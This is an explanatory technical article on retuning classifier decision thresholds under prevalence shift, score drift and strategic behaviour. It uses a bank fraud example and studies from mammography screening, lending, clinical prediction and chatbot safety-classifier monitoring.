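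Errors in the rates are harder to remove. If the bank measured its FPR at 0.60 on 1,000 legitimate payments, the standard error is 1.4 points. This adds 2.2 points of uncertainty to the prevalence estimate, which more new payments do not reduce. Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, where a classifier picks out the roughly 5% of bright spots in microscope videos of cells that are real biological events. They warn that an ordinary binomial confidence interval is not enough, because the estimate depends on the training data as well as the new data. They repeatedly resample both sets, retrain the classifier each time and measure how much the estimate varies.

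### Expectation–maximization

Estimating prevalence from a single cut-off leaves out how far above or below it each payment scores. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses the model's probabilities instead. The bank could correct every probability if it knew the new prevalence, and it could estimate the new prevalence by averaging the corrected probabilities. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the prevalence and alternates between these two calculations.

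Let b be the old prevalence and p_k the model's original probability of fraud for payment k. The first guess for π is b. The first step corrects each probability as if the current guess were right:

new p_k = (π/b) p_k / [(π/b) p_k + ((1 − π)/(1 − b))(1 − p_k)].

The second step replaces the guess with the average of the corrected probabilities over all N payments:

new π = (1/N) Σk new p_k.

The bank then repeats both steps, always correcting the original probabilities, until π stops changing.

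Suppose the running example's model is calibrated for 10% fraud and the prevalence has dropped to 1%. The original probabilities average 6.3%, which becomes the second guess. The next two guesses are 4.4% and 3.4%, and the estimate takes nearly 20 rounds to get within 0.1 percentage points of 1%. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds, but their classes were less rare and easier to separate.

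Each round increases the likelihood, which measures how probable the new data are at a given prevalence. Saerens and colleagues warn that EM can in principle stop at a local maximum below the global one. This shouldn't happen here, because the likelihood of each payment is a straight-line function of π, so the logarithm of the total likelihood is concave and has no such lower maximum. If the probabilities are correct, the standard error for 10,000 payments at 1% fraud is about 0.25 points, compared with 0.7 points for the estimate based on the cut-off of 0.60.

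Saerens and colleagues also give a test of whether the prevalence has changed at all. It compares the likelihood of the new data at the estimated prevalence with their likelihood at the old one. For two classes, the test statistic is

2 × Σk ln[(π/b) p_k + ((1 − π)/(1 − b))(1 − p_k)].

If the prevalence has not changed and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for n classes. With two classes, a value above 6.6 is therefore significant at the 1% level. They recommend correcting the probabilities only when the test is significant.

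### The Ringnorm experiment

To try the method, Saerens and colleagues used Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 features and two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each class, then applied it to nine test sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up between 10% and 90%. They did this ten times. Four of the nine prevalences give the picture:

| True prevalence | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true prevalence |
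|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

At a true prevalence of 10%, the EM estimate was almost 1.5 times the true value, yet the correction recovered most of the possible gain in accuracy. The overestimate had little effect on accuracy because it changed the classification only of cases near the threshold. The test for a change in prevalence was significant in all ten runs at every prevalence except 50%, where the prevalence had not changed and the test was never significant.

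The comparison puts the confusion-matrix method at a disadvantage, because Saerens and colleagues measured the error rates on the same data that trained the network, and networks usually make fewer errors on those data. The uncorrected accuracies imply that, in new data, the network correctly assigned about 88% of the first class and wrongly assigned about 10% of the second class to the first. At a true prevalence of 10%, it would then have assigned 17.6% of cases to the first class, almost the same as the corrected estimate of 18.1%. The two figures are also within about one percentage point of each other at the other prevalences in the table, so the correction seems to have changed almost nothing. Lipton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the rates on held-out data.

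Both methods were less accurate with less training data. With 50 training cases per class and a true prevalence of 20%, the EM estimate was 24.9% and the confusion matrix estimate was 28.5%. Shrinking the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 made little difference. On real diabetes data with the same true prevalence, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%. Using the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, and using the true prevalence raised it to 78.3%.

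### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

Because EM works directly with the model's probabilities, a calibration error can badly distort its estimate. Suppose the bank's model is calibrated for 1% fraud, except that it doubles the odds of fraud for every payment. If fraud in a new batch is still 1%, EM with b set to 1% would end up at about 9.8%. The first average is too high, so every probability rises in the next round, and that raises the average again. Inverting the error rates would still give 1%, because the bank measures those rates on the same miscalibrated model.

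Calibrating the model first removes much of the problem. Alexandari and colleagues (2020), cited by Iqbal and colleagues, found that EM was hard to beat once the probabilities were calibrated with a separate adjustment for each class. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) compares EM with a newer estimator on antibody data. The newer estimator was slightly more precise, but the two had similar absolute errors.

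For Jev, the commercial model, Iqbal and colleagues used the average prediction as b. For questions sorted by type, this average was within 5.2 percentage points of the true frequency of every class. On financial news, it implied that 41.0% of sentences were neutral, when 59.5% were. On social media posts, the averages for Jev and two similar models implied that between 44% and 58% of posts were hate speech, when 30.9% were. These averages describe the data before any shift, so the gaps are not errors in EM's estimate of a new prevalence.

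Surprisingly, EM did better when b was the model's own biased average than when it was the true class distribution. On financial news after a simulated shift, Jev's calibration error was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 after EM with Jev's average as b, and 17.2 after EM with the true distribution as b. The doubled-odds example shows why. The faulty model's average on the unchanged batch is 1.8%, and if the bank uses that as b, EM's estimate stays at 1.8% instead of climbing to 9.8%. The estimate is still wrong, but the model's permanent bias no longer appears as a change in prevalence.

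Iqbal and colleagues also simulated EM with deliberately distorted probabilities. With three classes and the most harmful distortion they tried, the estimated class shares put 2.5% of the total in the wrong class, compared with 28% when they ignored the shift. That is a good result when every class is fairly common, but an estimate off by 2.5 points would be useless to a bank trying to tell 1% fraud from 2%.

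### When the scores drift instead

Both methods assume that the scores within each class have not changed. Suppose fraud stays at 1%, but a gift-card promotion attracts unusual purchases. These make up 1.55% of legitimate payments, and their scores follow the same distribution as those of frauds. The FPR at a cut-off of 0.60 rises from 27.4% to 28.4%, and the flagged share rises from 28.05% to about 29.0%. If the bank puts the new flagged share and its old error rates into the formula, it gets

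(29.0% − 27.4%) / (91.9% − 27.4%) = 2.5%.

The bank then wrongly lowers its decision cut-off from 1.80 to about 1.33. The best cut-off has risen slightly, to 1.83, because a high score is now weaker evidence of fraud. At 1.33 the bank flags about 1,090 payments per batch and loses about 1,515. If it had kept the cut-off at 1.80, it would have flagged 500 and lost 1,280.

EM gives the same wrong answer. Write f0 and f1 for the old score distributions of legitimate payments and frauds, and ε for the share of legitimate payments that now look like fraud. The distribution of all scores is

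(1 − π)[(1 − ε)f0 + εf1] + πf1.

This is identical to the distribution for a prevalence of π + (1 − π)ε with no drift, here 1% + 0.99 × 1.55%, or 2.5%. No calculation on the scores can therefore distinguish the two situations, even though they need different cut-offs. On 10,000 payments, the likelihood-ratio test would almost certainly give a significant result for a change in prevalence when prevalence hasn't changed.

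The same drift does much less damage when fraud is common. At a prevalence of 10%, a one-point rise in the FPR raises the estimate to 11.4%, which lowers the decision cut-off only from 0.60 to 0.53. At a prevalence of 1%, false alarms outnumber detected frauds by about 29 to 1 at the cut-off used for estimating, so a small change in false alarms looks like a large change in fraud.

Comparing several estimates can reveal some kinds of drift. If every legitimate score rises by 0.03, the FPR at 0.60 again reaches 28.4% and the formula again gives 2.5%. But EM gives about 1.3%, and the formula at a cut-off of 2.5 gives 1.2%. Under pure label shift the three estimates should agree, apart from random error, so a clear disagreement suggests that something besides prevalence has changed. A single flagged share can't provide this check because it gives one equation with one unknown, and almost any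 share can be matched by some prevalence.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a fuller check, in which the bank would reweight its old labelled payments to match the estimated prevalence, then test whether their features look like those of the new batch. This should expose the promotion if the model's features include the type of shop, but it would miss legitimate payments that resemble fraud in every recorded feature. Lipton and colleagues also propose a simpler test that compares the distributions of the model's old and new predictions. Under label shift, a difference between them means that the prevalence has changed, but without that assumption it shows only that the data have changed in some way.

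These limits matter in practice because different kinds of shift often occur together. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested existing methods on several kinds of simulated shift. Many methods that handled a change in prevalence well did poorly on other shifts, and none was robust to all of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas call it "hopeless" to reason meaningfully about uncertainty in a new population without some information about the type of shift. Godau and colleagues recommend correcting medical classifiers with an estimated prevalence, but they tell users to verify first that the disease causes the features in the image. They also call validation on data from the new site indispensable.

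### What a small labelled sample adds

The bank can settle the question of the promotion by checking whether some recent payments were fraudulent. In a random sample of 1,000, it should find about 10 frauds if the prevalence is 1% and about 25 if it is 2.5%. If the bank treats 17 or more frauds as evidence for 2.5% and fewer as evidence for 1%, it will be wrong less than 4% of the time, whichever prevalence is true.

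Checking payments with high scores takes less work. About 30% of the payments above 1.80 are fraudulent if fraud has really risen to 2.5%, but only about 12% are if the promotion is the cause. Checking a random 100 of these payments would distinguish the two explanations with an error rate of around 1%, whichever is true, and the bank's reviewers may already be looking at them.

Measuring the FPR again would be a poor use of the same effort. The bank would need about 8,000 legitimate payments to reduce the standard error to half a point, and the rise is only one point. Seeing that the frauds are missing from the flagged payments is much easier than seeing the extra false alarms directly.

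Older labels can instead be used to repair the calibration before running EM. On financial news, Iqbal and colleagues recalibrated Jev with 775 labelled sentences from before the simulated shift. Its calibration error after the shift was 3.8 points, compared with 8.9 for EM without labels. On hate speech, the error was 7.1 points with 1,921 labelled posts and 25.4 without labels. But the researchers created the shift by resampling, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held. Labels from before a real change can't be used to check that assumption.

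Labels from high-scoring payments also cannot show whether some frauds have become subtler and now score below the cut-off. To find out, the bank has to check payments it let through, which is expensive because so few of them are fraudulent. At 1% fraud and a cut-off of 1.80, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about four frauds.

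## What retuning a threshold over time can and cannot repair

In late 2023, two breast screening services in London began running Google's mammography system alongside their human readers, without affecting anyone's care. The system scores each woman's mammograms and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score is above a cut-off. Researchers had chosen a cut-off for each service using scans from 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system then recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. By then the human rate was 4.7% at both services.

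The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new scans, so the system still ranked mammograms well and moving the cut-off was a sensible repair. New equipment probably explains part of the change. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model. The human readers had changed too, and were recalling fewer healthy women than in 2016.

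### Aiming for a recall rate

The researchers couldn't yet know which women had cancer, so they retuned the system by its recall rate, aiming for no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The first service met this target exactly, but at the second the system's rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's.

The recall rate is the share of women flagged, so it depends on prevalence and both error rates. Screening found cancer in 0.79% of the women in the deployment. Even if the system had caught every cancer, false alarms would have made up more than 10 percentage points of the first service's 11.3% recall rate. The recall rate therefore mostly reflects false alarms and provides almost no information about missed cancers.

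Holding the flagged share constant is also different from minimizing cost. In the running example at 1% fraud, the best cut-off of 1.80 flags 414 payments out of 10,000. Suppose something changes and the bank resets its cut-off so that it flags 414 again:

| What changes | Cost if the cut-off stays at 1.80 | Cost if the bank flags 414 again | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.4 | 1,348 | 1,197 | 1,197 |
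| Prevalence rises to 10% | 8,740 | 13,240 | 4,080 |
| Prevalence falls to 0.1% | 443 | 488 | 182 |

Keeping the flagged share fixed works perfectly when all the scores have moved together, as they might after a change of scanner. When prevalence changes, it moves the cut-off the wrong way. If fraud becomes ten times as common, the bank should lower its cut-off to 0.60. To keep flagging 414 payments, it would instead have to raise the cut-off to 2.41 and would miss two thirds of the frauds.

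The mammography target was safer than a fixed number because it followed the human readers, who would presumably recall more women if cancer became more common. But it also follows any change in the readers' habits, whether or not that change is an improvement.

The cases a system selects can also change while the share it selects stays constant. Takahashi, Yoshida and Yasuda (2026), in *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter*, selected the top 5%, 10% or 25% of users by measures such as follower count. Between 2020 and 2022, resetting the cut-off each quarter kept the share almost constant, but for many measures the selected users changed, and more of them differed between quarters that were further apart.

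### Matching the repair to the change

Medical statisticians have a ladder of updates for a model that no longer fits. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood samples, describes it: adjust the intercept, then the intercept and slope, then re-estimate the effects of the features themselves. The intercept a and slope b come from fitting recent outcomes to the model's old predictions:

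true log-odds = a + b × model's log-odds.

If the model is still calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1.

A change in prevalence alone moves only the intercept, a, because Elkan's correction adds the same amount to every case's log-odds. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* used an intercept-only update for a model that predicts heart complications in children with Kawasaki disease. About 2.4% of the patients at one hospital had the complication, compared with 9.7% at another. The odds differ by a factor of 4.4, so under label shift the intercept should move by ln 4.4, or about 1.5.

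Correcting the intercept can be enough even when many associations between predictors and outcome have changed. In a registry of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death differed significantly between periods. But *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that a model fitted to earlier patients still ranked later ones well, and its calibration slope was near 1. Only the intercept had moved, apparently because the other changes partly canceled out.

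A distorted score that keeps cases in the right order needs its slope recalibrated as well, or a more flexible curve. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. The share with severe thirst had hardly changed (51%, compared with 55% before) and the AUC was still 0.88, so checking prevalence and AUC would not have revealed the miscalibration. The calibration intercept was −1.23 and the slope 0.58. If both figures come from one fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% had an actual risk of about 51%.

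A bank with one fixed p* can repair both kinds of miscalibration by moving the cut-off, because the payments are still in the right order. Recalibration becomes necessary when the threshold varies between payments. In the running example, the naive Bayes model that counted all its evidence twice worked well once the bank raised its threshold from 4.8% to 20%. But in Elkan's card matrix, the threshold is 40% for a $10 payment and 2.1% for a $10,000 payment. On the distorted scale, these become 98% and 4.6%. The bank would need a separate correction for every amount, so correcting the probabilities once is much easier.

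Changing the cut-off does not change how the model ranks cases, so if the ranking gets worse, the bank needs a new model. In the running example, if the gap between the two mean scores falls from 2 to 1, the cost of a batch at the old cut-off rises by 735, from 1,197 to 1,932, and retuning recovers only 27 of that increase.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found the same limit in data on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans made before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Recalibrating it every year reduced the average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points but left the average AUC at 0.608. Retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans raised the AUC to 0.661. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the original model was trained on only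 two and a half years of loans.

A fall in AUC does not by itself show that a new model is needed, because AUC also depends on the mix of cases and varies by chance. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied a model that predicts which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. The model was retrained every year. When the slope relating score to outcome was held fixed and the outcomes were redrawn at random, the month-to-month variance of the simulated AUC was 78% of the variance of the real AUC, and 70% in later data. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%, but they suggest that most of the monthly movement in AUC may have nothing to do with the link between score and outcome.

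Xu separates the level from the slope by asking which loans ended early, given how many did. If T is the sum of the model's log-odds over those loans, the probability of that particular set is

exp(bT) / Z(b),

where Z(b) adds up the same expression for every possible set of that many loans. A change in the intercept multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so it cancels. A wave of refinancing can then double the number of early repayments without looking like a failure of the model. In data from 2016 to 2025, Xu's monitor for the level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for the retrained model and for one frozen in 2015. The main monitor for a falling slope never did. A second slope monitor, designed to detect changes during the period, signaled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018.

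### Too few positives

The bank also has to measure its error rates before it can react to them. Suppose it has 73 confirmed frauds, the number of cancers in the mammography deployment, and it missed 42% of them. The standard error of the miss rate is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 73) = 0.058,

so the 95% interval is about ±11 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 53%. To narrow this to ±5 points, the bank would need about 375 frauds, which at 1% prevalence means finding every fraud among 37,500 payments.

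Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points would take 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women. That is fewer than in the bank's case, because a rate closer to 0 or 100% varies less. At the deployment's cancer rate of 0.79%, each group would need 19,000 to 25,000 women, at least twice as many as the whole deployment included. The recall rate, which is the share of women flagged, is much easier to measure. The first service had 1,358 women in the period before retuning, enough to measure its recall rate of 11.3% to within about 2 points. Teams therefore tend to retune on the flagged share, even though the miss rate matters more.

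When events are rare, adding more negatives hardly helps. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, prove for a logistic model that the information about rare events grows with the number of events. They then used American birth records to test when a model of infant death could reliably identify which babies were above a referral threshold. A rule based on the share of all babies with an uncertain decision was soon met, because nearly all babies are clearly at low risk. But the decision was then still uncertain for more than half of the types of baby that might need referral. A stricter rule that considered only those babies was still not met after 300,000 births.

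Recalibrating on a small sample can make a model worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used simulated patients, whose true risks are known. In one test, 10% of patients had the outcome and the model's predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Refitting the intercept and slope on 100 local patients, only about 10 of whom would have the outcome, raised the average error to 3.5 points. With 500 local patients, refitting usually preserved or slightly improved the calibration, and it produced large gains only when the original model was poor.

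### Outcomes that come late or not at all

In the 2016 data, the mammography system caught 91% of the cancers that screening found at the time. When cancers found during 39 months of follow-up are also counted, it caught 54%, with the same cut-off and the same mammograms. The longer follow-up added 1,125 cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, and the system had flagged only a quarter of them. Some of these may not have been visible on the first scan, so 54% may understate how well the system detects cancer. The 91% figure overstates it, because a cancer that nobody found at screening can't count as a miss.

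A service that retunes after two weeks can't use the longer follow-up. During the deployment, the researchers followed women for three months, so the outcomes depended almost entirely on whom the human readers had recalled. The problem is milder for a bank, because most customers eventually notice a fraud, and worse for a lender, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

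If outcomes are available only for flagged cases, the bank can still judge whether to raise its cut-off by checking how many payments just above it are frauds. At the best cut-off, a payment scoring exactly at the cut-off has a 4.8% chance of being fraud. In the running example at 1% prevalence, about 138 payments score between 1.8 and 2.0, and 5.7% of them are frauds. If that share fell to 3%, these payments would cost more to check than to let through, and the bank should raise the cut-off. It would need several batches to be sure, since each has only about eight frauds in this band.

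To decide whether to lower the cut-off, the bank has to check payments it let through, but random checks find few frauds among them. About 195 payments score just below the cut-off, between 1.6 and 1.8, and 3.9% of them are frauds, so checking these payments finds frauds about nine times as fast as checking at random. But these checks can't reveal a new kind of fraud that scores close to zero, so the bank also needs a few random checks.

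When a process is fully automated, routine work no longer produces these labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits compare reports by different readers, which is impossible without a human report. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays, and warns against relying on reports of harm, since staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

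### Checking again and again

Suppose a bank tests every month whether its model is still calibrated, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If each test uses only that month's payments, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten months is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If each test uses all the data collected so far, the chance is lower, because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still above 5%. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated ten such tests and found a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports 38% for 100 tests on data from a simulated school trial.

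The simplest remedy is to plan the number of looks and divide the 5% among them. Ebrahim tested at 0.5% on each of ten looks, which brought the overall rate down to 3%. To do this, the bank has to know in advance when it will stop.

Tests that are valid at any time remove that requirement. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bank starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets on each new outcome before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the model's behaviour had not changed. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the bank raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, it can therefore check as often as it likes and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 20.

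In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) built a calibration monitor on this principle and tested it on 10,000 simulated streams. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. On average it needed 77 observations after an abrupt change, 189 after a gradual one, and 1,919 when the change spread through the data in stages. An older detector, ADWIN, did better in this test, with 0.9% false alarms and much shorter delays, but it has no guarantee for a stream that goes on indefinitely. Farran's monitor also raises an alarm if calibration improves. Its delays are measured in observations with known outcomes, so a bank that waits weeks for customers' complaints has to add those weeks.

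An alarm is only a reason to investigate. Ebrahim found that a standard calibration test on 35,000 hospital patients gave a p-value of 0.001 for a model whose predictions were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how many patients are near the threshold. Alarms based only on the inputs are even weaker evidence. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* found that reliably detecting a change in chest X-rays was not enough to show that the change harmed the classifier. The response to an alarm has to wait for outcomes, which label-free estimators can't replace.

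### How often to update

Choosing how often to update the cut-off is a trade-off between following random noise and letting the cut-off go out of date. Suppose fraud in the running example is steady at 1%, but the bank re-estimates the rate from 1,000 randomly checked payments before every batch and resets the cut-off by the formula. Each sample will contain about 10 frauds, give or take 3, and the resulting errors in the cut-off will cost about 22 per batch on average, or 2% of the total. If fraud doubles and the bank leaves the cut-off unchanged, it loses about 150 more per batch than it would with the best cut-off.

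The two losses are about equal when prevalence has risen by roughly a third. For smaller rises, the bank would do better to leave the cut-off alone. The noise adds little to the loss because the cost curve is nearly flat around the best cut-off and because only one number in the formula has to be estimated. Choosing the cut-off by trial and error on the same 10 frauds would be much less reliable.

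Models go out of date at very different rates. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared weekly retraining with none over several years that included major disruptions. Without retraining, the calibration error was 5.2 percentage points instead of 3.1, and the intercept was 0.32 instead of 0.03, so the children's odds of admission were about 38% higher than the model predicted. By contrast, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found no steady decay over a few days in models that predict clicks on adverts. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth, so a correction based on the first two days could make the fourth day's predictions worse. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was badly calibrated, but sometimes did harm.

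Many teams therefore update only when a monitor finds a problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023. Monitoring led to two recalibrations of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model, at such irregular intervals that a fixed schedule would have suited at most one of them. For deaths and pneumonia, the updates stabilized calibration but did not restore accuracy, as one would expect if the ranking had deteriorated. For readmissions, they restored both.

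On their loan data, Rahman and Tabassum compared yearly updates with a rule that updates the model only when the inputs have changed enough and retrains it only after a large change. Over nine years, the rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. With the rule, the AUC averaged 0.641, achieving more than half of the gain from yearly retraining. They assume that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, which puts the total cost at 12 units for the rule and 45 for yearly retraining.

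The rule's settings were chosen after seeing the same nine years, so a lender using it in 2010 might not have done so well. They were also chosen for stability, meaning how little AUC and calibration error changed from year to year. A nearly identical policy with one recalibration fewer had a lower average calibration error (2.6 points instead of 3.2), but it was not chosen because its results varied more. A lender would normally prefer a small error that varies to a larger one that stays constant. The confidence intervals for stability also overlapped, so the reduction in updates is the more convincing result.

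### Safety classifiers for language models

A company that offers a chatbot often uses a second model to decide whether each answer is safe to show. The company might naturally monitor the share of answers that this classifier blocks, but that share won't rise if users find a new kind of harmful request that the classifier doesn't recognize, because the harmful answers will pass. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out this weakness, which also makes a recall rate a poor guide to missed cancers.

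The system trains small probes that use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. It tracks passed and blocked answers separately, and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts stay more common than usual. The company then labels some recent cases and refits the probes. It accepts the update only if, on other labelled cases, the system catches nearly as much harm as before and blocks few additional harmless answers. If no update passes within the labelling budget, the company fine-tunes the classifier itself. The same order of repairs suits a bank, starting with the cheapest and ending with a new model.

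Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta. They added ten kinds of harmful content that the probes had not seen, one at a time, with ten random repetitions of each. The monitor detected the new content in all 100 episodes, but only after that content had grown to a median of 11.5% of traffic. Refitting the probes was enough in 79 episodes, and in 87 when the limit was the available data instead of the labelling budget.

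The new content came from categories in an existing dataset, so real attackers might be harder to detect. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels, and the repairs can only be as good as those labels. By default, the system reverses a verdict whose estimated chance of being right is below one half. That threshold is correct only if blocking a harmless answer is as bad as showing a harmful one. A company that considers showing a harmful answer 20 times as bad should block every answer with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful, which requires the probes' probabilities to be accurate near 5%. Sandoval and Topcu also note that a change can go undetected if it doesn't affect the number of doubtful verdicts. The company therefore still needs to label a random sample of the answers it let through, including those the probes rated safe.

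## When people change their behaviour in response to the threshold

A bank's choice of cut-off can change the prevalence and scores it was based on. A thief who learns that the bank stops payments above €500 may make two payments of €250 instead, and one who gets stopped often enough may give up. Elkan's framework treats prevalence and scores as independent of the cut-off. So does ordinary retuning, which adjusts the cut-off to changes that would have happened anyway.

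### An inspection game

The simplest case has no score. Suppose customers can cheat by disputing payments they made, and the bank can't tell false disputes from honest ones without checking them. Checking an honest dispute costs 1 and paying out on a false one costs 20, as in the running example. A cheat gains g if the bank misses the false dispute and loses f if the bank catches it.

If the bank checked every dispute, nobody would cheat, and the checks would be a waste of money. If it checked none, everybody would cheat. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which neither side can gain by changing what it does. The bank is indifferent between checking and not checking when

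π c_FN = (1 − π) c_FP,

so π = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). This is the formula for p*, so the prevalence of cheating settles at 1/21, or 4.8%. Customers are indifferent between cheating and honesty when the bank checks a share q of disputes such that (1 − q)g = qf, or q = g/(g + f). With a gain of €100 and a loss of €400, the bank checks 20% of disputes.

| | Disputes that are false | Disputes checked |
|---|---|---|
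| Original costs | 4.8% | 20% |
| A missed false dispute costs 40 instead of 20 | 2.4% | 20% |
| A cheat who is caught loses €900 instead of €400 | 4.8% | 10% |

Each side's payoffs determine only what the other side does. If misses become more expensive, the bank would want to check everything at the old prevalence of cheating, so customers cheat less until the bank is again indifferent between checking and not checking. Heavier penalties for cheating let the bank check less often but don't reduce cheating.

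Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the second prediction on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal 5 points from each other, and others could pay 5 points to inspect them and earn 10 for catching a thief. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Both theft and inspections fell under the harsher punishment, whereas the theory predicted that theft would stay at 50% and inspections would fall further, from 83% to 20%.

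Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran the opposite test with 200 people. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. People seem to respond to their own incentives as well as their opponents'. Psychology may not explain all of the gap between theory and behaviour. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) finds in simulations that high penalties suppress crime when the population is finite and subject to chance fluctuations. A bank can reasonably expect cheating to fall when misses become more expensive, but it shouldn't expect the rate to be exactly 4.8%.

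The result also depends on neither side moving first. In equilibrium, 10,000 disputes cost the bank about 9,500. If the bank could commit to checking slightly more than 20% of them, cheating would never pay and the cost would fall to about 2,000. The bank would find this policy hard to keep, because every customer it checked would be honest and it could save money immediately by stopping the checks.

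Moving first doesn't help an inspector who has the wrong incentives. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, shows that raising the rewards of an inspector who moves first can increase crime. An inspector who earns a bonus per arrest has a reason to keep inspections just below the rate that would deter crime.

### When prevalence depends on the cut-off

With an informative score, the bank chooses a cut-off t, and prevalence becomes a function π(t). The average cost per payment has the same form as before:

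π(t) c_FN FNR(t) + (1 − π(t)) c_FP FPR(t),

where FNR is the false-negative rate. The derivative of this cost is

π c_FN FNR′(t) + (1 − π) c_FP FPR′(t) + π′(t)[c_FN FNR − c_FP FPR].

The first two terms are the usual trade-off, and they cancel at the ordinary best cut-off. The last term is new, and its bracket is the extra cost of receiving a fraudulent payment instead of a legitimate one. In the running example at a cut-off of 1.80, the bracket is 20 × 0.42 − 0.04, or about 8.4. If a higher cut-off attracts more fraud, π′(t) is positive, so the last term is positive and the bank should set its cut-off lower than the usual formula gives.

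How much lower depends on how strongly criminals respond. Suppose prevalence is 1% at a cut-off of 1.80 and is always proportional to the share of frauds that get through. If the bank keeps measuring the prevalence correctly and resetting the cut-off to suit it, a bank that starts at 0.60 will move to 2.63, then 1.52, 1.95 and 1.73, and will settle at 1.80. That cut-off is the best one for the prevalence it produces, but it isn't the cheapest. Now suppose instead that prevalence is proportional to the cube of the miss rate, so that criminals respond much more strongly:

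| Prevalence varies with | Stable cut-off and cost | Cheapest cut-off and cost | Result of repeated retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate | 1.80, cost 1,197 | 1.57, cost 1,107 | Settles at 1.80 |
| The cube of the miss rate | 1.80, cost 1,197 | 1.53, cost 906 | Swings between 0.44 and about 4.7 |

In the second row, retuning works very badly, even though the bank always chooses the correct cut-off for the prevalence it has just measured. At a cut-off of 0.44, the bank flags a third of all payments and fraud almost disappears. The bank concludes that it hardly needs a filter and raises the cut-off to 4.7. Fraud then climbs to 13% of payments and a batch costs more than 26,000, so the bank goes back to 0.44.

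To find the cheapest cut-off, the bank has to know π′(t), which it can't learn by measuring prevalence at one cut-off. It could try different cut-offs in different regions, although this would overstate the deterrent effect if criminals moved from the strict regions to the lenient ones.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they predict. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution it produces, so retraining on that distribution returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on its own distribution. In the table, 1.80 is stable, and 1.57 and 1.53 are optimal.

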